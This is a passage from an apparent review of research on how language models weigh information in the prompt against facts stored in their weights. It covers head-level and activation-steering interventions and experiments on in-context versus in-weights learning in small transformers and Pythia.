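If C₃ and C₄ are equal, C₁ is 2 and C₂ is 1, the context answer gets e (about 2.7) times as much weight. Raising C₂ to 3 reverses the result without involving any other head. Li and colleagues also prove, under strong simplifications, that ordinary training on copying and factual recall produces such a head. A conflict therefore doesn't require separate memory and context heads, though a real network may have both.

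### Running the model twice

Li and colleagues designed JuICE ("Just Run Twice") to avoid the problem of changing inputs. It first searches for reliable heads using only four examples, scaling each head's output up or down and recording how the probability of the desired answer changes. A head qualifies only if scaling it doesn't lower that probability in any type of conflict, and JuICE typically keeps the best five.

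To answer a question, the model first runs normally while the software saves the outputs of the chosen heads. During a second run, the software adds a scaled copy of each saved output to the same head's output. A negative scaling factor subtracts what the head contributed in the normal run. The operator tunes the factors on separate data.

An invented example with two heads shows why the saved outputs help. Suppose head A adds information that lets a later head B find "London", and B then adds 5 to London's logit. Knocking out A makes B attend to "Poland" instead and add 3 to Warsaw's logit. Knocking out both heads removes the recalled answer, Warsaw, as well as the copied one, London, so neither logit rises. JuICE instead subtracts what A and B added in the normal run. With A's contribution gone, B adds 3 to Warsaw's logit, and subtracting B's saved output takes 5 away from London's, so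 Warsaw leads by 8.

The table shows how often two models gave the true answer, averaged over six kinds of fact. JuICE chose its heads using capitals only.

| Method | Gemma: no false text (%) | Gemma: one false sentence (%) | Gemma: false paragraph (%) | Llama 2 7B: no false text (%) | Llama 2 7B: one false sentence (%) | Llama 2 7B: false paragraph (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 78.1 | 11.3 | 0.2 | 82.5 | 25.9 | 0.2 |
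| Instruction to use memory | 78.1 | 29.6 | 10.5 | 82.5 | 55.0 | 19.8 |
| PH3, with 200 examples | 61.2 | 41.1 | 42.4 | 80.6 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| JuICE with a single run | 76.7 | 59.4 | 52.7 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| JuICE | 79.1 | 75.3 | 73.4 | 82.2 | 82.5 | 83.0 |

With JuICE, both models answered almost as accurately after a false paragraph as they did without any false text. The models therefore still had the fact and could retrieve it. Without the second run, accuracy on prompts with false text was 8 to 21 points lower, so that run accounts for a good part of the improvement. But for Llama 2 with one false sentence, PH3 did as well as JuICE. The choice of method mattered more in Gemma and with longer false texts.

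JuICE can also make models follow the context. Li and colleagues tested this on passages with swapped names and on four tasks from *Memo Trap*, which asks for an unusual ending to a familiar phrase. Averaged over the five tasks, the share of Gemma's answers that followed the context rose from 45.0 to 66.2 percent with JuICE, compared with 60.0 percent for PH3 and 51.1 percent for context-aware decoding. On proverbs, it rose from 26.5 to 74.6 percent with JuICE, so the same kind of intervention can weaken habitual wording as well as stored facts.

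JuICE, like the decoding methods for retrieval, still requires the operator to decide which source to favor. It carries out that decision much more reliably than a prompt instruction, but it needs access to the network's internal activity and an extra run of the model.

### A single direction

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) studied how a model chooses between the two answers, rather than which heads supply them. They reasoned that a model must find the answer in memory, find the answer in the context and decide between them. To isolate the decision, they wrote pairs of prompts with the same false statement and question but opposite instructions. After "The capital of France is London", the first prompt told the model to ignore the context and the second told it to listen only to the context. A model got credit for a pair only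 if it answered "Paris" to the first and "London" to the second.

They fine-tuned instruction-following versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on this task, and the models reached 85 to 95 percent accuracy. Giving Llama worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it helped somewhat. The model had to follow both instructions reliably, because otherwise the two runs would often give the same answer, and comparing them would show nothing about the choice.

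Minder and colleagues then used activation patching to look for a small set of layers that changed the answer. They copied attention outputs at the last position from a run with one instruction into a run with the other. A model with 32 layers has more than 4 billion combinations of layers, too many to test, so they found a continuous range of layers that introduced the new answer, then added later layers that had been suppressing it.

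In each of the three models, they found a single direction in one layer that encodes which source the model follows. If u is a vector of length 1 in that direction and x is the layer's activity, the number u · x shows where the model stands between the two sources. An experimenter can set it to a chosen value k with

x′ = x + (k − u · x)u

This formula leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. If the value is usually about 3 when a model follows its context and −2 when it follows its memory, setting it to −2 should make the model answer from memory, whatever the prompt told it. (These two values are only for illustration.)

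Minder and colleagues searched for the direction separately in the fine-tuned model of each of three families. The direction they found also controlled the same family's pretrained model and ordinary instruction-following model, which had not had this fine-tuning. It worked even with prompts that didn't mention which source to use. The fine-tuning therefore probably didn't create the direction, though it was needed to find it.

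This is better evidence of a general control than Yu and colleagues' head for place names, because the direction separates the choice of source from any particular answer. Models that did better on the task also separated the two kinds of answers more clearly along this direction. It is still unclear what sets the value of u · x in an ordinary conflict. In the experiments, researchers set it by instruction or by hand, but a model reading a web page has to use cues such as the page's reliability and the model's own confidence. An experimenter could vary those cues and measure whether u · x changes as Bayes' rule requires.

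### Many features instead of one direction

Another method, SpARE, describes the model's activity in much finer detail. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few items from a long list of directions, called features:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its strength. In any given case, most features have zero strength. Researchers hope that individual features correspond to recognizable properties, such as a topic or a tendency to copy.

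*Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024) introduced SpARE, which identifies the features related to using the context or memory. While the model answers, SpARE removes the features linked to the unwanted source and adds those linked to the other. It steered models in both directions better than context-aware decoding and other methods of changing activations. Context-aware decoding was particularly weak at making models use memory. SpARE also did better than putting examples of the desired behavior in the prompt. A survey, *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), reports a gain in accuracy of 10 percent over similar methods and 15 percent over contrastive decoding, which includes context-aware decoding.

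The survey also reports that SpARE detects signs of a conflict in the middle layers. A product could use this signal to warn the user that a document contradicts what the model would otherwise answer. The value along Minder and colleagues' direction is more useful for predicting which source the model will follow, because it distinguishes answers that follow the context from answers that ignore it.

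The selected features probably leave out some that matter. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested steering on several other writing tasks and found that keeping only the top-scoring features, as is usually done, misses lower-ranked ones that resemble them. Adding these improved the steering. The paper didn't test conflicts between context and memory, but the same weakness could affect any method that treats features as independent.

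### Control without a full explanation

There is strong evidence that these interventions cause the change in answers, but weaker evidence that they act on the model's normal decision, because an answer depends on a long chain of steps and a change at any of them can alter it. In Pythia-1.4B, two different heads had similar effects. In GPT-2 small, changing the question worked about as well as strengthening two heads. If heads in layer 9 copy "London" and heads in layer 10 suppress it, an experimenter can make the model answer "Warsaw" by changing either set, without learning why it originally answered "London".

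The role of the feed-forward layers is also unsettled. Ortu and colleagues found that attention contributed more to the outcome, but Jeripity Venkata cites evidence that feed-forward layers overwrite information from the context with information from the weights. He also cites evidence that some attention heads attend to the right passage but fail to keep its content while the model writes. These failures would matter more in long answers than when the model only has to complete a prompt with a city's name.

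A complete account would have to predict how a model responds to changes in the prompt. As described earlier, Pythia-2.8B repeated the false capital much more often when a paragraph about plant cells separated it from the question. Fouilhé and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with a simple account based on induction heads, which feature in many descriptions of copying and are usually expected to copy more strongly from recent text. A complete account would also have to explain why Qwen3-14B reversed nearly every answer when an unfinished sentence beginning with "Of course" replaced the question.

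Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and examined answers of one or a few words. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it answers, and each word becomes part of the context for the next. If it writes "Warsaw" while thinking and later repeats it, the final answer is copied from the context, although the fact came from the weights. To trace such a choice, researchers would have to find where in the reasoning the model first settled on a source, and they can't do that by examining only the last position.

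## In-context and in-weights learning in transformers trained from scratch

Experiments on attention heads usually start with a trained network that can already copy from the prompt and recall information stored in its weights. To find out how training produces both abilities, researchers train small transformers from scratch on artificial data.

It is often unclear whether a large language model needed the prompt to answer a question, because nobody can list everything in its pretraining data. With artificial data, the experimenter decides which associations stay fixed throughout training, so that the weights can store them, and which are also available in the context. Small models also take little enough compute that experimenters can train them hundreds of times.

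In most of these experiments, a model can solve a training example either by in-context learning (ICL), which here means finding the answer in the prompt, or by in-weights learning (IWL), which means recalling a memorized answer. Researchers can't tell from the training score which one the model used, so they add test sequences on which the two give different results.

### Handwritten characters with fixed labels

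Many later studies adapt a task from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). The task uses Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class with a number as its label, and in the basic task that number never changes during training. A training sequence has eight images, each followed by its label, and then one more image, the query. A 12-layer transformer has to predict the query's label.

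In some sequences, called "bursty", three of the eight pairs showed the query's class. Three other pairs showed a second class, so that the model could not succeed by repeating the most common label. In the remaining sequences, the researchers drew every pair at random.

The in-context learning (ICL) test used two classes that the model had never seen, with four images of each. For each sequence, one class was randomly labeled 0 and the other 1. The score compared only the model's probabilities for 0 and 1, so random guessing would score 50 percent. The in-weights learning (IWL) test kept the labels from training but left the query's class out of the context. Random guessing on this test would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

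Neither test contains a context-memory conflict, because the model has no stored label for the new characters in the ICL test, and the context in the IWL test contains nothing relevant. Chan and colleagues also ran the ICL test on classes from training, whose stored labels do contradict the 0 and 1 labels in the context. Scores were only slightly higher than with new classes. But the score only compares 0 with 1, so it doesn't measure how often the model would have given the stored label instead.

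### Burstiness, rare classes and changing labels

A word is bursty if its occurrences cluster. Suppose a name appears 20 times in an archive of 1,000 pages. Its occurrences could be spread evenly, one every 50 pages, but they might all fall in one four-page article. A reader who sees the name once in that article will probably see it again soon.

In the Omniglot task, the context of a bursty sequence always contains the answer. A non-bursty sequence has eight random pairs from 1,600 equally common classes as its context, which includes the query's class only about 0.5 percent of the time and so is almost always useless. As Chan and colleagues raised the share of bursty sequences, models got better at in-context learning and worse at in-weights learning.

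With 90 percent of sequences bursty, ICL also improved and IWL declined as the number of classes rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored images brought it to 12,800. Each class is rarer when there are more of them, but this only partly explains the weaker memorization, because the model with 1,600 classes had memorized much less even after the same number of exposures per class. ICL needed both burstiness and a large number of classes.

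The researchers also gave each class several possible labels and picked one at random for each sequence. Many words are ambiguous in a similar way. "Bank" can mean a riverside or a business, but it usually keeps one meaning within a passage. If a character's label may be 7, 30 or 212, the model can use its weights to narrow the choice to those three numbers, but it needs the context to determine which one applies. In-context learning improved as the number of labels per class increased.

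Variation among the images of a class also favored ICL, which surprised the researchers because it makes the task harder. ICL generally improved as each class went from one repeated image to noisy copies and then to drawings by 20 people. The variation evidently hampered memorization more than it hampered matching. Recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, never got above chance on the ICL test, although they had as many layers and parameters as the transformer.

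### A skewed distribution lets both coexist

In all of these experiments, a model that was good at ICL was poor at IWL, and the reverse. Large language models clearly do both. Chan and colleagues suspected that the difference came from having made every class equally common. In language, a few words are very common and most are rare, roughly according to a Zipfian distribution, in which the probability of the item with rank x is

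p(x) ∝ 1 / x^α

The exponent α sets how skewed the class distribution is. With four classes and α = 1, the probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, or 48, 24, 16 and 12 percent. With α = 0, each class has 25 percent, and with α = 2, the most common class has 70 percent. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes account for about 29 percent of draws, while the class ranked 10,000th comes up about once in 100,000 draws.

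The model learned only from context when there was no skew, but with a strong skew it memorized the common classes and lost ICL. With an exponent of α = 1, it did well on the ICL test and also recalled the labels of the ten most common classes. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, though Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may differ under other training conditions.

In-context and in-weights learning coexist here, but they handle different classes. At every exponent, the model remained at chance when it had to recall the less common classes. Similarly, Pythia-12B kept to the true capital far more often for common country names than for rare ones. But the ICL test of the model trained from scratch used unseen characters, so it doesn't show what the model would do if the context gave a very common character a new label.

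### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues had trained their models for about 500,000 steps. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports training for up to 50 million steps, during which ICL rose, peaked and then slowly disappeared. The training loss, which measures the error on training sequences, kept falling, so a developer could not have detected the decline in ICL from the loss alone.

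In the earlier study, ICL faded somewhat when part of the training data was non-bursty. That is easy to explain, because ICL can't solve such sequences. In the 2023 experiments, however, every sequence was bursty, so the model could have kept reading each answer from the context.

Deeper models were no better at keeping ICL. With more classes, ICL peaked higher and declined more slowly. A Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 delayed the peak considerably, and with an exponent of 2, ICL never appeared. The researchers also replaced the characters with clusters of token vectors from LLaMA models. When ICL emerged in these runs, it always faded, and sooner than with images.

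Singh and colleagues found that L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, kept in-context learning (ICL) from declining for as long as they trained the model. At those settings, the model instead lost the little in-weights learning (IWL) it had acquired. An even stronger penalty made ICL decline again. Penalizing only the feed-forward layers or only the image encoder also helped, but penalizing only the attention layers did not. Many researchers link stored associations to the feed-forward layers, so Singh and colleagues take this result as a sign that memorization displaces ICL.

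Wider networks kept in-context learning (ICL) for longer. But when the researchers trained models on data that only ICL could solve, width didn't consistently help, whereas it did help on data that only in-weights learning (IWL) could solve. Wider networks therefore seem to have more room for both kinds of learning, rather than being better at ICL in particular.

### How an induction head reads a label

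It was less clear what replaced ICL, because scores on the IWL test rose only very slowly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues investigated this in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) by reproducing the fading in a network small enough to analyze in detail. The network has two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. The researchers used 12,800 classes of 20 images each and shortened each sequence to two image-label pairs and a query whose class always appeared in the context.

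ICL in such a network relies on an induction head, which needs two layers. An example input sequence is character X, label 24, character Y, label 25, and then X again as the query.

1. In layer 1, a "previous-token head" at the position of each label attends to the image just before it and copies information about that image into the label's vector. The vector at 24 now carries a trace of X, and the one at 25 a trace of Y.
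2. In layer 2, the induction head at the query compares X with these traces. It finds the match at 24, attends to that position and copies the label to the output.

Without the first step, the vector at 24 would contain no information about the image before it, so the second step would have nothing to match. A one-layer network trained on the same data never learned in-context learning.

### The strategy that replaces it

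The 2025 study used four tests. In the table, training always paired X with 24, Y with 25 and Z with 26, and the query is X.

| Sequence | Context | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Training | X 24, Y 25 | 24 |
| ICL test | X 0, Y 1 | 0 |
| IWL test | Y 25, Z 26 | 24 |
| Hybrid test | Y 24, Z 26 | 24 |
| Flip test | X 25, Y 24 | 25 if the model follows the context, 24 if it follows its weights |

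On every test except the IWL test, the score compares only the two labels in the context, so guessing gives 50 percent.

The flip test creates a full context-memory conflict, much like the reversed labels that researchers have given to large models. Early in training, the network followed the context. Between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, both strategies were present, and the balance shifted toward the stored label. After 20 million sequences, by which point each class had been the query about 1,500 times, the network gave the stored label almost every time.

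In a run 16 times as long, the network named the right label on the in-weights learning (IWL) test only 0.08 percent of the time, compared with 0.008 percent for guessing. It scored 98.7 percent on the hybrid test, where the right label is in the context but next to the wrong image. The network could pick out an image's label when it was in the context but could hardly ever produce it otherwise. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning.

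People can similarly recognize an answer in a multiple-choice test that they couldn't have recalled. A closed-book test can therefore mislead researchers who study conflicts. It would have found almost no knowledge in this network, yet that knowledge completely overrode the context in the flip test. It is unknown whether large language models also hold facts that they can recognize but not recall, but the possibility is another reason for caution with experiments that list the memory answer among the options.

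### Shared parts

Attention patterns show how the hybrid strategy works. At the end of training, heads in layer 2 attend from the query to the label it was paired with during training, regardless of which image that label follows in the context, and copy the label to the output. When the researchers forced one head to attend more to the right label or more to the wrong one, the output changed accordingly.

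These are the same layer 2 heads that served as induction heads earlier. The change is in layer 1, where the heads at each label start attending to the label itself instead of the previous image. Singh and colleagues believe that layer 1 then adds something like a typical image of the label's class, learned during training, though they couldn't confirm this directly. If so, layer 2 would still find the label whose vector resembles the query, but the resemblance would come from the weights instead of an image in the context.

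One test of this mixed weights from different moments of a single training run. Replacing the network's current layer 2 with the final one barely changed its behavior, except at the very beginning of the run. When layer 1 was instead frozen at some point, behavior stopped changing from then on.

This makes it harder to sort heads into those that use memory and those that use context. A layer 2 head in this network always copies from the prompt, even when the weights determine what it copies. GPT-2 XL seemed to behave similarly when Jin and colleagues gave it one true and one false statement about a capital. It copied the true capital from the text.

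The overlap also explains why ICL appears even though the network eventually stops using it. The researchers trained a network on data with new random labels in every sequence, which only ICL can solve. The network made hardly any progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when they supplied layer 2 and the output weights from the end of an ordinary run. ICL therefore emerged more easily when a competing strategy was also possible, because learning that strategy helped to form a part of the network that both need.

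Those borrowed weights came from a run that had passed through ICL, which could have left a trace in them. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network on data that only the hybrid strategy can solve, and borrowed weights from it instead. Its layer 2 enabled ICL when taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. Earlier and later versions didn't work, presumably because the layer was at first too undeveloped and later too specialized.

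They also switched this network to the ordinary data, on which either strategy works, at various stages of training. ICL appeared and faded as usual when they switched early, but never appeared when they switched late. ICL thus depends on the hybrid strategy being partly but not fully formed. The paper calls this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term for firms that do both at once.

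### When in-context learning lasts

A small mathematical model reproduces this course of events. It has four vectors, of which a belongs only to ICL, d only to the hybrid strategy, and b and c to both. Asterisks mark the values that training should reach, and ⊗ multiplies vectors so that all three in a product must be right for the product to be right. The loss is

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

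The first factor is the error of ICL plus a constant μ, and the second is the error of the hybrid strategy. The last term penalizes keeping both a and d, just as a head in layer 1 can't fully attend to two places at once. The α in this term is unrelated to the Zipf exponent. In the simulation, a has 20 numbers and d has 160, so ICL is quicker to learn.

The constant μ determines whether ICL lasts. Suppose ICL has become perfect, the hybrid strategy still has an error of 1, and the last term is negligible. With μ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so training can reduce it further by improving the hybrid strategy, which eventually replaces ICL. With μ = 0, the loss is zero, so training makes no further changes and ICL remains.

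In the real network, ICL probably has a small permanent disadvantage because it must match the query to a different drawing of the same character each time, whereas the hybrid strategy matches it to a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the relevant image in the context identical to the query, while keeping 20 drawings per class. ICL then appeared and stayed, and the network followed the context in the flip test until the end of training. ICL also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer model with feed-forward layers, though it fades so slowly in that model that it doesn't disappear completely even on the ordinary data.

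In the small network, ICL appeared only with one of the three methods the researchers tried for encoding token order. With feed-forward layers and only five drawings per class, ICL faded and later returned. The account of shared heads is well supported for this network but may not describe others.

### A race between two parts of the network

Other researchers explain the same phenomena without appealing to shared parts. In *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning*, Reddy (2024) showed that a minimal attention-only network reproduces the effects of burstiness, many classes and skew. He and Nguyen later attributed the sudden onset of ICL to the way attention layers build on each other, which produces a long plateau in the loss and then a sharp drop.

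Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, asked why models switch from in-weights learning (IWL) to in-context learning (ICL) as the number of training items grows. One possible explanation is that they run out of capacity to memorize. In their task, each item is a random vector with one of two labels, and the context holds N labeled items, one of which is a copy of the query. The network has one attention layer followed by feed-forward layers. With N = 100, it memorized when the training set had well under 10,000 items and developed ICL when it had well over 10,000.

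The feed-forward layers could have memorized far more than 10,000 items, so room wasn't the limit. Nguyen and Reddy propose a race in which the feed-forward layers memorize while the attention layer learns to match, and the two simply add their contributions to the output. As memorization reduces the loss, it leaves less error for the attention layer to learn from. ICL emerges only if it takes less time than memorization. Their theory gives the time for ICL as

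t ≈ N · √(2π) · e^(−β₀)

where β₀ is the strength of the matching operation when training starts. The time to memorize K items grew in their measurements as K^0.7. Setting the two equal gives a threshold for K that grows as N^(1/0.7), or N^1.43. Doubling the length of the context should therefore raise the threshold about 2.7 times. Experiments with the full network gave an exponent of 1.41, which is very close for a prediction made in advance.

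The formula also explains why identical experiments can end differently. Lowering the starting value β₀ by 0.5 makes ICL take 1.65 times as long to acquire, which can be long enough for in-weights learning to happen first. In about 250 runs near the threshold, most networks either acquired ICL fairly early or never did, and few acquired it late.

Nguyen and Reddy's theory predicts that ICL develops fastest when memorization is impossible, since nothing else reduces the loss. In Singh and colleagues' 2025 study, however, ICL stalled under that condition. The difference in tasks may explain this. Nguyen and Reddy join each item and its label into one token, so their network doesn't need a previous-token head or the two-step process that caused the delay in the 2025 study.

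Their explanation of fading is also narrower, because in their model ICL fades only if regularization weakens the attention layer while the feed-forward layers slowly keep memorizing. That agrees with the finding that a penalty on the feed-forward layers protects ICL. But ICL faded without any regularization in the 2023 experiments, which this model doesn't predict.

### A gate between two predictors

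Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, describe the choice with a formula that could apply to each input separately. (The lead author is Bryan Chan, whereas Stephanie Chan led the Omniglot study.) The model's output is

f(x̃) = α(x̃) · g(x) + (1 − α(x̃)) · h(x̃)

Here x is the query and x̃ is the query together with its context. The predictor g uses only the query and what the weights store about it, while h uses only the labels in the context. The gate α(x̃) lies between 0 and 1. The ideal gate is 1 if g would make no more errors than h on new data, and 0 otherwise.

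The two predictors improve differently. With C possible labels and n training examples of a given query, the extra loss of g from not having seen enough examples is about

((C − 1) / 2) · ln(n) / n

With ten labels, that is 0.21 after 100 examples and 0.03 after 1,000. The loss of h has a floor that depends on how many labels in the context are irrelevant. If four of eight are, the floor is about 0.13 under the paper's bound with its illustrative settings. In that case, the context is likely to be the better guide at first, and the weights become the better guide as examples accumulate.

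Unlike the race theory, this one predicts that a single model will rely on its weights for common items and on the context for rare ones, and will lose ICL for each rare item as it becomes familiar. It also predicts that ICL will fade earlier when contexts contain more irrelevant labels. The first prediction matches the Zipfian result. The theory doesn't explain why ICL fades when both predictors could do equally well, as in the 2023 experiments, unless imperfect matching puts ICL at a slight disadvantage there too. The gate is also an assumption, and the formula doesn't specify which part of a transformer would compute it.

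### A trade-off between fit and complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, study what an ideal learner would do rather than how the network's parts work. In one of their tasks, the network sees the colors of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next color. A memorizing predictor assumes the urn is one of those in the training data, while a generalizing predictor assumes it could be any urn from the distribution that the training urns were sampled from.

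Suppose all balls are red or blue, and training contained only two urns, one with 20 percent red balls and the other with 90 percent. A new urn yields five red balls and five blue. The generalizing predictor, which starts with every proportion equally likely, gives red a probability of (5 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 0.5. The memorizing predictor puts nearly all its probability on the 20 percent urn and gives red a probability of only about 0.24. It uses the context only to choose among the urns from training. The hybrid strategy in the character task is similarly limited, because it uses the context to choose among labels but not to learn a new pairing.

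Transformers trained on this task, on linear regression and on item-label pairs all behaved like one predictor or the other. They generalized when the training data contained more distinct urns. At intermediate diversity, they generalized first and memorized later. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and fit. Training starts with a bias toward simple solutions, and memorizing many urns is complex, but it fits the training data better. As data accumulate, the better fit outweighs the complexity. The model's output is an average of the two predictors, weighted by how strongly the evidence so far favors each.

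With three adjustable numbers, this account predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly, according to the paper, even in conditions that the researchers hadn't used to set those numbers. Its most distinctive prediction is that doubling the number of tasks more than doubles the time until generalization gives way to memorization. Nguyen and Reddy's exponent of 0.7 doesn't contradict this, because it describes memorization without competition from ICL. Their theory also predicts that memorization slows dramatically once ICL has removed most of the loss.

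The accounts also differ about a network halfway through the transition. On a single flip sequence, an ideal gate would use only one source, and might choose differently for common and rare characters, while an average would spread the probability over both labels. Overall accuracy could be 50 percent in either case, so researchers would have to examine the probabilities on individual sequences to distinguish the two.

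### From character labels to language models

In these experiments, two solutions that a network can learn compete during training. The training sequences never contain a contradiction, because the context and the fixed labels agree. With a counterfactual document, the conflict arises only when the model answers. The flip test shows that the outcome of this competition during training can determine whether the model follows a contradictory context when it answers. On the same test, the same network followed the context at one stage of training and ignored it at another.

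For language models, that link is mostly an assumption. Learning a label from an example differs from accepting a sentence about the capital of Poland, and a model could lose one ability and keep the other. The artificial tasks also train the network on only one kind of question, with a few thousand items repeated many times. Pretraining text probably repeats the most famous facts often enough for a comparison, but most facts appear far less often.

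When Singh and colleagues published the first study of fading in 2023, nobody had documented it in a large language model. They suggested that the large vocabulary and Zipfian skew of language might delay it, and warned that developers who train small models for very long could lose ICL without noticing. Qwen3 was later trained on 120 times as many tokens as Pythia, yet with the usual question format Qwen3-14B almost always followed a false statement about a capital. Longer training evidently doesn't always make a model less responsive to its context, although the two families differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be a clean test.

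The most direct evidence from a language model comes from Bryan Chan and colleagues, who fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google model, to memorize certain data. They report that this reduced its ability to learn from context, which shows that memorization can weaken ICL in a model trained on ordinary text. But fine-tuning on a narrow set of prompts repeats the same material much more than pretraining does, so the experiment doesn't show that ICL would fade during pretraining.

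## How pretraining and post-training set the balance

The transformers in the character task only learned to label images. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a setup closer to ordinary language modeling, training small language models on invented biographies. They changed one property of the training text at a time and tested whether each model answered from the context or from what it had learned in training when the two conflicted.

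### Fifty thousand invented people

The model was an 8-layer transformer trained to predict the next token. Its training text described 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. Kim and colleagues wrote every biography in several wordings and kept some of the wordings for the tests, so that a model couldn't pass by repeating a memorized sentence.

The researchers ran three tests throughout training. For recall, the model completed a sentence about a person from the training text, with nothing else in the prompt. For context use, the prompt contained paragraphs about three people who weren't in the training text, and the model answered a question about one of them. For conflict, the prompt contained an altered paragraph about a person from the training text. They reported memory answers and context answers as shares of all replies, so a reply that matched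 neither lowered both shares.

In the first training text, each fact appeared only once per document. The model learned to recall facts but never learned to use context, so it always relied on its memory when the two conflicted. This follows from next-token prediction, because when the model had to predict a birth city, the city had not appeared earlier in the document, and using the earlier text could not reduce the error.

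The second training text had two differently worded paragraphs about each of three people, in random order. The model still had to recall a fact at its first mention, but it could copy the fact at the second if it found the right person among the three. It learned to use context before it learned to recall facts. That order makes sense because one copying procedure works for everyone, while recall requires storing 200,000 separate facts.

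When the context conflicted with its parametric knowledge, this model consistently gave the context answer, even though it assigned the correct answer an average probability of 0.998 when given no context. The earlier paragraph had never been wrong during training, so the model never learned to discount it.

### One error in a hundred

Kim and colleagues then replaced each fact in the first paragraph of a document with a random alternative 1 percent of the time, and left the later paragraph correct. The model still followed the context at first, but it came to rely on its memory as its recall improved.

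Their explanation is that copying was now right at most 99 percent of the time, so recall became the better guide once it passed that level. Bayes' rule gives the same threshold. Let r be the probability that the earlier paragraph is right, and C the model's confidence in its memory answer. If the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong answers, the odds of the context answer against the memory answer are

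[(1 − C) / C] · [r / (1 − r)]

With r = 0.99 and C = 0.95, the odds are about 5 to 1 in favor of the context. With r unchanged and C = 0.997, the average confidence of the model trained on this text, the odds are more than 3 to 1 in favor of memory. If the text has no errors, r is 1 and the odds favor the context at any confidence below certainty. The previous model had learned to favor the context in this way.

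The shift made the model worse at answering from context. By the end of training, it answered only 31.5 percent of questions about unfamiliar people correctly, even though the context contained the answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that copying decayed from lack of use, because the weights already held the facts about everyone in the training text. The model's attention also moved from the answer in the context to the person's name in the question. In-context learning faded similarly in the character task.

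### Rare facts keep context use alive

Third, the researchers changed how often each person appeared, replacing the even distribution with a Zipfian one (exponent 1) so that a few people were common and most were rare. The table shows accuracy on unfamiliar people at the end of training.

| Errors in the first paragraph | Everyone equally common (%) | Zipfian distribution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5 | 84.0 |
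| 5% | 16.8 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 14.1 | 57.4 |

Rare people appeared too seldom in training for the model to store their facts reliably, so copying from the context continued to reduce its error on them, which kept the general copying ability in use. In conflicts, the model came to favor its memory for the most common 5 percent of people but kept following the context for the rarest 5 percent. It did so even though it could recall some facts about the rare people without the context, as the formula predicts when confidence is low.

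A skewed distribution without errors didn't produce this pattern, and the model mostly followed the context however confident it was. The amount of skew also mattered. With an exponent of 0.5, context use eroded, and with an exponent of 2, most people appeared too rarely for recall to develop.

Recall also failed when the text described 100,000 or 200,000 people who all appeared equally often. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity. But if training lasted just as long, each person also appeared only half or a quarter as many times, which may have been too few for the model to learn the facts.

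The effect of the errors was hard to reverse by adjusting the strength of the attention heads that did most of the copying. In the model trained without errors, switching these heads off cut context answers about common people from 69.5 to 7 percent. In the model trained with 1 percent errors, doubling their strength raised context answers only from 1.75 to 17.5 percent.

The paper warns that developers who remove repetition and even out their data too aggressively may damage a model's ability to combine in-context information with parametric knowledge. This applies mainly to repetition within a document, which deleting duplicate web pages would leave in place.

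### The same sequence in Pythia

Kim and colleagues repeated their tests with countries and capitals on Pythia, whose weights are public from many points in pretraining. Pythia learned to use invented capitals from the prompt before it could recall real ones. When the prompt conflicted with its memory, it first followed the prompt and later shifted to memory, and the shift was stronger in larger models. Olmo-7B, another model with published checkpoints, developed similarly. Unlike the small model trained on evenly distributed biographies, Pythia remained good at using context for unfamiliar names.

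At the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the memory answer in 86.8 percent of conflicts and the context answer in 5.3 percent, but these shares apply to one prompt format. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, repeating a false statement about a capital made every Pythia model prefer the false answer.

The match in timing supports the account, but it is weaker evidence than the biography experiments. Nobody changed the repetition, errors or skew in Pythia's training text, so the checkpoints can't show which of them caused the shift.

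### Longer contexts and weaker storage

If a model stores facts because it sometimes has to predict them without help from the context, then giving it more context during training might lead it to store less in its weights. Suppose a novel names a character's home town 16 times at regular intervals. If developers split the book into 16 training sequences, the model has to predict the town 16 times without an earlier mention to draw on. If the whole book fits into one sequence, it has to do so only once.

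Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026), in *Information Abundance Paradox*, tested this idea in pretraining. They trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 750 million parameters, on 10 billion tokens from long books, and varied only the length of the training sequences, from 512 to about 32,000 tokens. Scores on language understanding and on multiple-choice questions answered without documents peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined, while next-word prediction was best at around 8,000. The pattern was the same at all four sizes, even though training on longer sequences used more computation.

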